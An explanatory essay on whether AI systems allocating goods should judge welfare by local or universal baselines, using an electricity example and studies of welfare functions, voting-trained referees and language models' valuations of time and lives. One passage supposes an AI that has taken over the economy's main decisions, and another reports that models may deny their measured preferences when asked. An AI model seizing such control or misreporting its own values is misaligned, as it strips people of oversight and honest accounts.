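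A vaccine study in Guinea-Bissau soon revived the argument over local and universal standards. Researchers at the Bandim Health Project, a Danish–Guinean research centre, planned to enrol 14,000 newborns and give half of them a hepatitis B vaccine at birth and the other half at the six weeks that national policy specified. CIDRAP News' *WHO criticizes CDC-funded vaccine study in Africa as unethical* reported in February 2026 that nearly one in five people in the country had chronic hepatitis B, and that the researchers did not plan to test mothers for it.

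In Bandim Health Project's *Ethical Questions Raised About the planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Trial*, the researchers replied that no child would receive fewer vaccines than under national policy, which again uses the local baseline. WHO rejected this argument in its *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau*, saying that a shortage of resources cannot justify withholding proven care in a study. It put the vaccine's effectiveness at preventing mother-to-child transmission at 70–95%.

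The Bandim researchers' second argument did not depend on Guinea-Bissau's poverty. They accepted that the vaccine prevents hepatitis B but said that nobody knew its overall effect on health when babies receive it at birth together with two other vaccines. WHO replied that there was no credible sign of danger that would justify putting newborns at risk. This disagreement is about evidence, and the researchers' argument would have to hold in Denmark as well as in Guinea-Bissau. Angell had allowed for this kind of argument in 1997, when she thought a placebo-controlled tuberculosis trial in Uganda might be ethical if doctors genuinely doubted that the drugs would help, but not because Ugandans usually went without them.

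Guinea-Bissau's government prohibited hepatitis B vaccine trials in children in January 2026. In October, after reports that a US-funded trial in babies might go ahead, the health minister said the suspension was still in force. By November the trial had been abandoned, according to Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau*, and officials were considering introducing the birth dose in early 2027, about a year ahead of schedule.

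### Need, price and feasibility

Agencies tend to use universal standards to measure need and local ones to set prices or decide what is feasible. This makes sense because how badly off someone is and what a given budget can do for them are separate questions, and the answer to the second often depends on local wages, roads and hospitals.

In practice, the choice is less consistent. *Burden of infectious disease studies in Europe and the United Kingdom* reviewed 102 studies that calculated years of life lost, of which 63% used a global reference life table and 33% used a national or regional one. Australia's health statistics agency uses the 2010 Global Burden of Disease table for its own population, although it could use an Australian one. By contrast, *International burden of cancer deaths and years of life lost from cancer* compared seven countries, including India, South Africa and the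 United Kingdom, using each country's own life expectancy. *Methodological considerations in injury burden of disease studies across Europe* holds that national tables rule out this kind of comparison.

An AI that gathers figures from published research could easily mix the two. If it added up years of life lost from studies that used national tables, it would understate the losses in countries where people die young, and the error would not show in the totals. It would have to check which life table each study used, but the European reviewers found that some studies did not report one.

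What looks like a limit on feasibility may be the result of somebody's decision. AZT was unaffordable in much of Africa given the price its manufacturer charged and the aid rich countries provided. Six hours of electricity may be the most the grid can supply to Southside while Northside gets 24. An AI that accepted the 6 hours as a local constraint would be overlooking the role of its own schedule. Local conditions are a sound basis for judging feasibility only when the decision-maker cannot change them.

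### Who decides what is universal?

Critics of universal standards often call them parochial, meaning that they are really the local standards of powerful countries. Mbidde's complaint about ethical imperialism was one example, and Nussbaum's list of central capabilities is open to a similar objection. The GBD table uses the lowest death rates found among large countries, and an association of doctors writes the Declaration of Helsinki. Few of the people affected by these standards helped choose them.

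One reply is that a standard's origin does not show whether it suits other people. Researchers in the United States and France first proved that AZT protects newborns from HIV, but a child in Uganda has as much reason to avoid infection as a child in Paris. Angell similarly argued that people everywhere probably respond alike to a treatment unless there is specific evidence that they do not. This reply is strong for survival and basic health, but weaker for a standard that includes a judgement about what to give up for health or safety, such as how much of a small income a household should spend on safer wiring.

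The people at risk seldom set the local standard. In Uganda, the standard of care for pregnant women was no treatment because of drug prices and health budgets, not because the women had chosen it. Critics called a trial in Guinea-Bissau "neocolonial", though its researchers had defended it by appealing to local policy and ethics review. The national ethics committee had approved the trial, but the government stopped it. Developments Today's *WHO Issues Rare Public Condemnation* quotes WHO's director-general as saying that a sovereign country could decide whatever it wanted, but that going ahead would be unethical. The government and WHO both ended up opposing the trial, so a contrast between local and foreign values does not describe the dispute well.

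A universal standard can also be too low when it is based on local ones. The World Bank bases its international poverty line on the lines of the poorest countries, so it applies to everyone a level chosen by governments with very little money to spend. If officials in those countries have come to expect less for their citizens, the international line will be lower as a result. The GBD researchers avoid this by starting from the best results anyone has achieved, but every country falls short of the resulting standard.

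The two methods would give very different minimums for electricity. Suppose the five poorest towns on a grid regard 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 hours a day as adequate. An AI that followed the World Bank's approach might use the middle figure, 4 hours, and count nobody in Southside as deprived. An AI that followed the GBD approach would use the best supply anywhere, 24 hours, and count Northside as deprived too whenever a fault left it with 22. Both minimums are universal, but neither method produces the 8-hour minimum that would count only Southside as deprived.

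## How would a welfare-maximising AI settle a conflict between rich and poor?

An AI that only maximised welfare would decide from how much good an hour of power does in each town and how one household's gain weighs against another's loss, regardless of what either town was used to. Suppose it can divide 30 hours of electricity a day in any way between one household in Northside, which now gets 24 hours, and one in Southside, which gets 6. To choose, it needs a *social welfare function*, a rule that ranks outcomes based on everyone's welfare levels.

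### Four ways to rank the outcomes

Write u₁ to uₙ for the welfare of n people.

- A utilitarian maximises u₁ + … + uₙ.
- A prioritarian maximises g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where g rises with welfare but more and more slowly, so that gains to the worse-off count for more.
- The maximin rule maximises min(u₁, …, uₙ), the welfare of the worst-off person.
- The sufficiency rule minimises the total shortfall below some adequate level s, which is max(0, s − u₁) + … + max(0, s − uₙ). It makes an absolute standard the AI's whole objective.

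The first three are closely related. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) judge automated decisions by the benefit b each person gets from them, and list four conditions economists have proposed for ranking outcomes. An outcome that is better for everyone must rank higher. Changing which person gets which benefit must not affect the ranking. People who get the same benefit in both outcomes must not affect how the two compare. Multiplying everyone's benefit by the same number must not change the ranking either. Any continuous function that meets all four conditions adds up, across people, bᵅ if α is positive, ln(b) if α is zero, or −bᵅ if α is negative. With α = 1 this is a simple total. Lower values give more priority to people with less, and as α falls without limit the ranking approaches maximin.

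The choice of α can matter a great deal. In an example from the same paper, one system gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Maximin favours the first system because one person would get 0.02 less under the second. An α between 0 and 1 strongly favours the second system.

A local baseline can enter even here. Heidari and colleagues measure benefit by comparing what a system predicts for a person with that person's true or deserved outcome. If the system predicts salaries, someone who earns $20,000 and someone who earns $200,000 get the same benefit from an accurate prediction. The function then has no inequality between them to correct, however much priority α gives to people with less.

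Suppose that a household's welfare in either town is ln(hours), so that each doubling of its supply does it the same amount of good. A utilitarian moves hours between the towns until one more hour would do equal good in either, which happens at 15 each. A prioritarian and a maximin planner also choose 15 each. A sufficiency planner who sets the same 8-hour minimum for both towns has no reason to prefer this split to 22 and 8.

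The rules differ more if the Southside household's old appliances waste half the power they use, so that its welfare is ln(hours ÷ 2). The prioritarian rule in the table uses g(u) = −e⁻ᵘ.

| Rule | Northside and Southside, same appliances | Northside and Southside, wasteful appliances in Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 15 and 15 | 15 and 15 |
| Prioritarian | 15 and 15 | 12.4 and 17.6 |
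| Maximin | 15 and 15 | 10 and 20 |
| Sufficiency (8 useful hours) | at least 8 each | at least 8 and at least 16 |

The utilitarian sends Southside no extra power because, on this scale, a 10% increase in hours adds the same welfare no matter how badly the appliances work. With 15 hours each, Southside's household is worse off than Northside's, but a utilitarian considers only where the next hour would add more welfare.

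### Can anyone compare two people's welfare?

All these calculations assume that the AI can compare welfare between households. A utilitarian has to compare gains and losses, and a maximin planner has to compare levels. A prioritarian has to compare both, as does a sufficiency planner who adds up shortfalls.

In 1938, Lionel Robbins recalled a story about a British official in India who tried to explain Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this and preferred to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction. But he doubted that comparisons of welfare between people could be scientific, and he thought no observation could prove the Brahmin wrong. If Northside's household made the same claim and a utilitarian AI believed it, the best split would be about 27.3 hours for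 Northside and 2.7 for Southside, so the AI would take power from the poorer town.

John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, answered that people compare welfare all the time by imagining themselves in another person's place with that person's tastes. He thought people are alike enough in body and mind that we should not assume large hidden differences between those who seem similar in every relevant way. This is a good reason to reject the Brahmin's ten-to-one ratio and to require evidence from anyone who claims an extraordinary capacity for happiness, though it doesn't give an exact exchange rate between people's welfare.

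Harsanyi also proved a theorem in 1955 about how to combine people's welfare. As Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, the theorem assumes that the social ranking obeys the usual axioms for choice under risk, and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, the ranking must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, but the theorem does not determine the weights. A weight of ten for a Brahmin and one for an untouchable would satisfy it as well as a weight of one for each, so the case for equal weights has to rest on people's similarity or on a moral commitment to equality.

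### How a loss weight protects an inherited advantage

Now suppose the AI's designers think people should not lose what they are used to, and have it multiply every loss from the accustomed level by a loss weight L. In experiments on loss aversion, the average is close to 2. Northside's household stands to lose from its 24 hours and Southside's to gain on its 6. If n and s are their new hours, the AI maximises

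ln(s/6) − L × ln(24/n), with n + s = 30.

Another hour in Southside adds 1/s, and an hour less in Northside subtracts L/n. The AI stops moving power when these are equal, so the best split gives Northside L times as many hours as Southside.

| Loss weight L | Northside's hours | Southside's hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 or more | 24 | 6 |

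When the loss weight L is 4, no hours move, because the first hour is worth four times as much in Southside as in Northside and the weight exactly cancels that advantage.

If the AI had to move either 6 hours or none, Southside would gain ln(12/6) = 0.69 and Northside would lose ln(24/18) = 0.29. The gain is 2.41 times the loss, so the transfer is worthwhile only if L is below 2.41.

With logarithmic welfare, a planner who weights losses by L leaves any inherited ratio up to L unchanged and reduces larger ones only to L. If extra hours lost value faster, in inverse proportion to the square of the hours a household already had, the planner would protect ratios only up to √L. It would then leave Northside's four-to-one advantage unchanged only if L were at least 16.

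The AI protects whichever town happens to start with more. If an engineer had once connected the towns the other way round, the same formula would protect Southside. At L = 2 the AI would move 4 hours, leaving the towns with 20 and 10. It would move no more even after people got used to that schedule, because the ratio would already be 2.

The AI could instead apply the extra weight only while the disappointment lasts. Suppose it plans for ten years and Northside's household needs one year to adjust. The loss then has a weight of 2 for one year and 1 for the other nine, or 1.1 on average, and the best split is about 15.7 and 14.3. Most of the difference between this split and 20 and 10 comes from treating a temporary feeling as permanent.

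### When money stands in for welfare

An AI cannot observe welfare directly, so its designers might measure it by what people would pay to avoid a harm. Suppose one person earns $60,000 a year and another earns $3,000, and each would pay 1% of their income to avoid the same illness. The richer person would pay $600 and the poorer one $30. An AI that adds up willingness to pay will count the richer person's illness as 20 times as bad, so it will choose to prevent that one case over 19 cases among people as poor as the second.

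Nothing about the illness justifies this. If welfare is the logarithm of income, losing 1% of income reduces both people's welfare by the same amount, so their answers measure the same harm in different units.

Economists can correct for this with equity weights. A common formula is

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η.

With a reference income of $60,000, the richer person's weight is 1 whatever the value of η. If η = 1, the poorer person's weight is 20 and their $30 counts as $600, so the two illnesses are equally bad. If η = 1.5, the weight is about 89 and the $30 counts as roughly $2,680, so the poorer person's illness counts about 4.5 times as much as the richer person's. If η = 0.5, the richer person's illness counts about 4.5 times as much as the poorer person's.

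An exponent above 1 can express a factual judgement, a moral one, or both. The factual judgement is that a dollar loses value faster as income rises than the logarithm implies. If so, giving up 1% of income hurts a poorer person more, and their willingness to give it up to avoid the illness suggests that the illness is worse for them, perhaps because they would miss work and go hungry. The moral judgement is that people who are worse off deserve extra priority even when the harm to them is the same. A designer who applies both should avoid counting the same disadvantage twice.

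The weights apply to costs as well as benefits. Suppose preventing either illness costs $300. Without weights, the AI would treat only the richer person. With η = 1, treating the poorer person has a weighted benefit of $600, which exceeds the $300 cost if the richer person pays. If the poorer person has to pay, the weighted cost is $6,000 and the treatment is not worthwhile. Equity weights can therefore justify paying for a poor person's safety without justifying a rule that makes poor people buy more safety than they want.

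An AI could make the same mistake by running an auction. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on neural networks that design auctions, including a type that encourages honest bids and is "efficient", meaning that goods go to those who desire them most. But bids measure desire in money. If a household in each town would give up the same share of its income for an hour of power, the richer household will win even though both bid honestly.

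### What AI researchers have proposed

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people can and has taken over the main decisions in the economy. They consider several goals it might have. If it cared only about the least well-off person, it would redistribute consumption from rich to poor until everyone was equally well off. If it maximised average utility, it would care only about total consumption and ignore who consumed it.

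The second result follows from how they write the formula. They apply the utility function to humanity's consumption as a whole, whereas the utilitarian in the two towns applies it to each household separately, and ends up dividing the power equally without any special concern for equality. Growiec and Prettner also give a more general formula, in which total utility depends on

(c₁^μ + … + cₙ^μ)^(1/μ),

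where the c's are individuals' consumption and μ sets how much the AI dislikes inequality. At μ = 1 only the total matters, and as μ falls without limit only the poorest person does. If redistribution costs nothing, though, any μ below 1 leads to equal shares. An AI with a slight dislike of inequality would then divide a fixed total in the same way as one that cared only about the poorest.

The rules again produce different allocations when power is lost in transfer. Suppose the line between the towns loses half the power sent along it. If welfare equals ln(hours), a utilitarian would take 6 hours from Northside to give Southside 3, leaving the towns with 18 and 9 hours. A maximin planner would take 12 hours to give Southside 6, leaving both with 12.

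Growiec and Prettner add that an AI's welfare function is certain to differ from what some people want, so bad outcomes for many people are plausible even if the AI's goals are aligned with humanity's in principle.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) suggests choosing principles for AI using John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. He thinks people choosing this way might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose from it. A strong version of this principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. If the principle applied globally, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people before it counted as value-aligned.

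Gabriel's condition goes further than Rawls did. Rawls, as quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, held that inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society", and he meant the principle for the basic institutions of a single society. The difference matters in Southside, where the household is the worst off on this grid but still better off than one with no electricity at all. A grid controller can do nothing for a household without electricity, so Gabriel's condition makes more sense as a test of how a society develops and uses AI than as a rule for every system.

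### Maximising welfare with a limit on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a method for designers who want an AI to maximise total welfare without harming anyone too much. They describe each person's preferences as a list of numbers, θ, for how much that person values each feature of the available options. A second list, ψ, summarises how the AI's choices tend to affect those features. They call it the AI's *impact*. A person's welfare is the sum of the products of the two lists, θ · ψ. The designer then solves

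maximise w₁(θ₁ · ψ) + … + w_N(θ_N · ψ), subject to θᵢ · ψ ≥ bᵢ for every person i,

where N is the number of people, w is each person's weight and b is the floor below which their welfare must not fall. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution is the same as maximising an ordinary weighted total after giving extra weight to certain people, who all sit exactly at their floor. A designer can also set floors for groups, although a group's floor protects only its combined welfare, and some of its members could still lose heavily.

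Wojtowicz and colleagues use a random choice between the two options as their baseline, which is neither a local baseline nor an absolute standard. Suppose the AI decides each day which town gets a spare hour, worth 1 unit of welfare to Northside and 4 to Southside. Compared with a coin toss, always choosing Southside would leave Southside 2 units a day better off on average and Northside half a unit worse off. A utilitarian would always choose Southside. With a floor of zero, meaning neither town may do worse on average than under the coin toss, the AI would have to toss the coin. With a floor of −0.25, it could send the hour to Southside three days out of four. A strict floor protects Northside against any one-sided use of the spare hours, unless the AI can make up for Northside's loss in other decisions.

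Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbots' answers. The last set covered 2,387 people who had each compared at least 20 pairs of answers. Maximising total welfare left some of them worse off than choosing at random would have, and so did the standard method of training on everybody's pooled ratings. The floors eliminated harm beyond the chosen limit, but average welfare fell as the floors became stricter. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people.

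They also found that training on pooled ratings has, on average, the same effect as answering each question by following a randomly chosen rater. Whoever recruits the raters therefore sets the weights. If nine in ten raters came from Northside, Northside's raters would decide nine in ten answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the weights and floors.

Robbins's problem remains, because the method infers the strength of people's preferences from their choices. In its statistical model, a preference looks stronger the more consistently someone acts on it. If a rater is tired or distracted, they will seem to care less than a decisive rater, even if the decision matters more to them.

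### Which redistribution do people vote for?

Alternatively, the people affected could choose the rule. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained an AI to divide money in a way players would vote for. Four players received coins in each of ten rounds. One always got 10, and the other three got 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. Players could keep their coins or put them in a common fund, which grew by 60% before a "referee" shared it out.

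The researchers compared the AI's rule with three familiar ones. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of their 10 coins, and three poor players each put in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| How the referee shares the fund | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| By coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| By share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

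The third rule, liberal egalitarian, measures each contribution against what the player started with. This is a kind of local baseline for what people give instead of what they get, so it favours the poor. A poor player who gives everything gets more credit than a rich one who gives more coins but only half of what he has.

The AI learned a variation on this rule that judged contributions mainly relative to what each player had, but returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half of what they had. A total of 2,508 people played under the AI's rule and one of the others, then voted on which to play again for money. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against sharing by coins contributed and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. Under the most unequal conditions, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, but the difference between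 the two was not reliable.

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), a preprint of the same study, reports that the AI also beat human referees whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid for each vote they won. Of 244 players, 63.3% preferred the AI. The human referees tended to give poor players too little credit for giving generously from the little they had.

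The votes are good evidence that people will accept a rule that favours those who start with less, at least when everyone contributes. They are weaker evidence about Northside, because the players lived in Britain and the United States and the researchers assigned their starting coins at random, so nobody had earned an advantage or built a life around it. The screen also presented equal shares as the "original" earnings, before the referee changed them. Players may have seen equal shares as the natural starting point, and might have voted differently if the screen had started from each player's own contribution.

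Three of the four players in every unequal group were poor. If the rich outvoted the poor, training an AI to win votes could favour the rich instead. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that such an AI could sacrifice a minority, and suggest adding protections like those in law. They also say they don't want AI to make policy without human intervention.

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) later extended the method to shared resources that can run out. They trained an AI to distribute such a resource among people who could give some of it back. The AI produced a larger surplus than simpler rules by giving out less when the resource was low and temporarily giving less to people who did not reciprocate. The researchers then wrote an explainable rule based on what the AI had learned. This rule performed about as well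 and was more popular with players.

### What do people choose when they don't know their place?

Votes partly reflect self-interest. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, reduced its influence by hiding people's positions from them. Participants joined a group of four to harvest trees in an online game, although the other three members were really computer programs. Some positions in the group were much more productive than others. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, either to help the most disadvantaged members or to maximise the total harvest by helping the most advantaged. In half of the conditions, participants didn't learn their own position until after they had chosen.

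The researchers recruited 2,508 people for five studies and kept 2,101 after exclusions. In the largest two, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high behind the veil as among people who knew their position. Odds 2.6 times as high mean that if half of those who knew their position had made this choice, about 72% of those behind the veil would have. In the two smaller studies that also found an effect, the odds were 9.3 and 4.5 times as high, but with wide margins of error.

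Participants then moved to new positions and chose again, all knowing where they stood. In the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil stuck with helping the disadvantaged, even though they would now have gained by switching. Only 30% of those who had known their position from the start did so. In the first study, references to fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil and attitudes to risk for only 6.5%, so the veil seems to do more than make people cautious.

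The fifth study found no reliable effect. It replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", so participants had to judge from charts. With only 235 participants, it could have missed a real effect, but the word "disadvantaged" in the original descriptions may also have prompted people to think about fairness.

The participants could choose only between helping the worst-off and maximising the total, so the studies cannot show whether they would have preferred a compromise. An older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer did offer one. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes how 34 groups of five students considered four principles for distributing income: maximising the lowest income, maximising the average, maximising the average with a guaranteed minimum, and maximising the average with a cap on inequality.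 Weidinger and colleagues report that this line of research found support for combining a guaranteed minimum with maximisation. Rawls had predicted that people would put the worst-off first, and Harsanyi that they would maximise the overall return, so neither prediction fits exactly.

### Would people stop producing?

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes a dilemma for an AI that allocates resources. Equal allocation may discourage people from contributing, which is a common objection to it, while allocation in proportion to contributions may increase the advantages that some have already accumulated.

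Koster and colleagues found that contributions fell from round to round when the referee shared the fund equally. They trained a second AI on simulated players who maximised their own returns. In unequal groups, it paid mainly the three poor players and neglected the rich one. When real people played, the rich ones soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up worse off, including the poor. Of the 736 people who tried both AIs, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitations of human behaviour.

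A welfarist can reply that a properly designed AI takes these effects into account before it redistributes anything. Suppose Northside's households generate some of the power themselves and would generate less if they had to share it. An equal split of 12 hours each would give a total welfare of ln(12) + ln(12), the same as the present ln(24) + ln(6). A utilitarian would therefore prefer equal sharing to the present division as long as the total stayed above 24 hours, meaning that less than a fifth of the power was lost. A maximin planner would prefer it as long as the total stayed above 12 hours. In both cases an unequal division might do better still, because it would preserve more of the incentive to generate power.

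The reply depends on the AI correctly predicting how people will respond. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, a system that learned to set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. The simulated workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income from one year to another. Real people have more ways to respond, and an AI that underestimated their responses could redistribute too much.

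### Is Northside entitled to its 24 hours?

Robert Nozick objected that theories like these treat goods as if they had appeared from nowhere. In his view, people are entitled to what they have acquired fairly, and nobody may take it from them just because it would do more good elsewhere. Gabriel describes such rights as limits on what an agent may do to achieve the best overall result. He adds that they may be hard to build into an AI that learns by maximising a score.

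The floors proposed by Wojtowicz and colleagues don't solve this problem, because they protect people's welfare but not their property. An AI could take a Northside family's generator and give the family better hospital care in return, and the family's welfare would stay above the floor. Nozick would still say the AI had violated the family's rights.

A welfarist can respect property for practical reasons, because people invest and plan more when they expect to keep the results. An AI that redistributed wealth after every small change in need would destroy that expectation. This justifies stable rules, including rules that sometimes prevent a useful transfer, but it does not justify exempting all existing wealth from redistribution.

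Someone who accepts Nozick's view also has to show that Northside is entitled to its supply. If its residents paid for the power station under a fair contract, they have a strong claim. If a government ran the first power lines to the town where its officials lived, decades of 24-hour supply don't establish a claim, and Nozick thought that past injustices could require correction. In a study by Charité and colleagues, participants redistributed less money between strangers when the starting sums depended on test scores, which suggests they thought the source of an advantage matters. An AI that knows only how many hours of power each town gets cannot tell how Northside got its advantage.

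### Utility monsters

Nozick also imagined a *utility monster*, a being that gains far more from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. A utilitarian would have to give it every resource. Northside's household would be a milder version if an hour of power did four times as much for it as for Southside's at the same level of supply. Northside's welfare would then be 4 × ln(hours), and a utilitarian would give Northside 24 of the 30 hours and Southside 6.

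The towns already have that division, and an AI with a loss weight of 4 would leave it in place. Giving a rich household's losses four times the weight protects the household as much as believing that it is four times as sensitive to every hour. A designer who would reject that belief as snobbery should also be wary of the weight.

One reply is that utility monsters probably don't exist among humans, for the reason Harsanyi gave. Needs do differ, and a household with a dialysis machine may get far more from an hour of electricity than its neighbour does, but few people object to giving such a household more.

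Changing the social welfare function is a less reliable reply. Maximin would stop the monster by giving Northside 2.3 hours and Southside 27.7, because Northside's household needs very little power to be as well off as Southside's. But it seems unfair to give a household so little power because it uses power well. A sufficiency rule would guarantee both households a minimum but give the AI no guidance on how to divide the rest.

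An AI is more likely to meet people who only sound like utility monsters. If it divides power according to how strongly households say they need it, each has a reason to exaggerate, and the better-connected town may do so more effectively. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that an AI can remove this incentive by counting only which option each person prefers, not how strongly. A household that claimed to care ten times as much would still have one vote. But with 1,000 households in each town, a vote on who should get the next hour of power would be a tie, even though that hour would do four times as much good in Southside.

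## What baselines do today's language models apply?

A language model that advises on money, medicine or electricity will treat some conditions as normal and others as harmful, even without instructions on which is which. Its developer could set this baseline in written rules. Otherwise the baseline depends on patterns the model learned in training, which researchers have to infer from its answers.

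### What developers' rules settle

OpenAI describes its *Model Spec* (2025) as the company's formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). One of the document's red-line principles is that nobody should ever use the models to facilitate "critical and high severity harms", such as crimes against humanity. The principle covers every deployment, so it works as an absolute standard, and a crime against humanity is no less forbidden in a country that has seen many of them. But the principle sets no welfare baseline for judging lesser harms, such as a two-hour power cut.

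Anthropic's considerations for weighing harms also apply to lesser harms, but Anthropic doesn't set a baseline there either, or tell the model to expect less for people who are used to less. It wants the model to have the values and knowledge to act well in any circumstances, though it acknowledges that clear rules are more transparent, more predictable and harder for users to get around. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic may also add guidelines on specific subjects such as medical advice, and these often supply context the model lacks. Such a guideline could set a baseline for its field.

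If the AI in the two towns had a written minimum of 8 hours of power, both towns could check whether it was meeting that minimum. An AI that relied on judgement might notice that Southside's clinic needs power all night, which a rule might not cover. But it might also have learned from its training data that 6 hours is normal for a place like Southside.

### What is an hour of someone's time worth?

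The study by He and colleagues of payments for a 60-minute delay directly tests whether models adjust to where people live. The model decides for a user who has already paid for an appointment and has no other plans that day. The user would wait in a room with snacks and a bathroom and get a partial refund. The model accepts or rejects offers between $1 and $25, and within each wording of the prompt only the offer and the user's country change.

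The overall averages are $12.20 for Europe and $7.50 for Africa, but the models differ widely. The table shows the lowest payment each would accept.

| Model | Africa | Europe | Variation between countries explained by mean income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 82% |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 39% |
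| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 24% |

GLM-5.2 required almost six times as much money in Europe as in Africa, while Mistral Large 3 required similar amounts in both. The study recorded any threshold above $25 as $25, so the figures for models with higher thresholds may hide further differences between countries.

He and colleagues also tried three equivalent wordings of the prompt, such as saying that the user "is located in" or "lives in" a country. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 gave similar results with all three. GPT-5.4 Mini treated nearly all countries alike under the first wording but not the other two. Under the third, Mistral Large 3 held out for $25 in all 193 countries, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in most. For these three models, whether the user's country made any difference could depend on the wording.

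An assistant that acts for the user can often fairly accept less on behalf of someone in a poorer country. Someone who lives on $5 a day and has a free afternoon would probably be glad to wait an hour for $20, which is four days' income. A model that requires at least $25 everywhere treats users equally in dollars but turns this offer down. Adjusting for income also follows common practice in transport economics, where researchers often express the value of time as a share of earnings. For low- and middle-income countries, He and colleagues cite an estimate of about half of after-tax wages.

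The same figures look much worse if the AI works for whoever caused the delay. An airline that used GLM-5.2's thresholds to compensate passengers would pay an African passenger about a sixth of what it paid a European for the same lost hour. It would save money because the passenger was poor. Income-adjusted values of life raise the same objection when some people create a risk and others bear it. A local price is therefore easier to defend when it helps a user decide what to accept than when it limits what someone else owes the user.

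Country is also a crude guide to income, since a lawyer and a street vendor in Lagos would get the same advice. Income doesn't explain the whole pattern either. He and colleagues predicted each country's figure from its national income per person, adjusted for local prices. About half of African and European countries got more than predicted, compared with 28% of Asian countries and 24% of South American ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 gave every South American country less than its income predicted. Purchasing power can't justify these lower figures, because the predictions already account for it.

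He and colleagues note that a delay may also bother people less where delays are common, but they did not test whether the models assumed this. A model that assumed it would be using a local baseline in the strict sense, and would value people's time least where delays already waste the most of it.

### How many American lives for one Japanese life?

The best-known study of the subject, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), found that models often valued lives in poorer countries more than lives in richer ones, the opposite of what the prices for waiting alone might suggest. The researchers presented models with pairs of outcomes, asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer, and required them to answer A or B. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

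They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Their statistical model gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and some random variation σ(x), so that

P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the function that turns a position on the normal distribution's bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model chooses each half of the time. For lives saved in a given country, the utilities closely followed a logarithmic curve,

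U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives, and a and b are numbers fitted for each country. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that gives the same utility as a given number in another.

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, treated one Japanese life as equivalent to about ten American lives. It also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and Chinese lives above American ones. Concern for the worse-off might explain why Pakistan ranked above the United States, but not why Japan did, since Japan is also rich. The researchers add that a model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

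The size of these rates is less reliable than their order. Suppose a is the same for two countries. Setting their utilities equal gives

lives in country 2 per life in country 1 = exp((b₁ − b₂)/a).

Because the formula is exponential, a moderate shift in a model's answers can change the headline rate a lot. With a = 1, for example, a gap of 2.3 between b₁ and b₂ gives a rate of ten to one, while half that gap gives about three to one.

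A critic reran the experiment with the released code and found that the valuations depended on the prompt's wording. The original prompt doesn't state what happens to the group the model doesn't choose, so the critic changed each option to say that one group survives and the other dies. With the original wording, the rerun found that GPT-4o valued an American life at 0.16 of a Japanese life. With the added information, the figure rose to 0.60, and the value of a Nigerian life fell from 1.87 Japanese lives to 1.21. The order of the three countries stayed the same, but most of the inequality disappeared.

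The paper's first author replied that the prompts were meant to have the model judge each outcome relative to an assumed baseline state of the world, not to present an either-or choice. The critic objected that the results would then not measure what a life is worth. If you hear that a Nigerian has recovered from malaria, the news is almost entirely good, because malaria is common in Nigeria. If you hear the same about an American, you also learn that an American caught malaria, which might mean an outbreak. You could therefore prefer the news about the Nigerian while valuing both lives equally.

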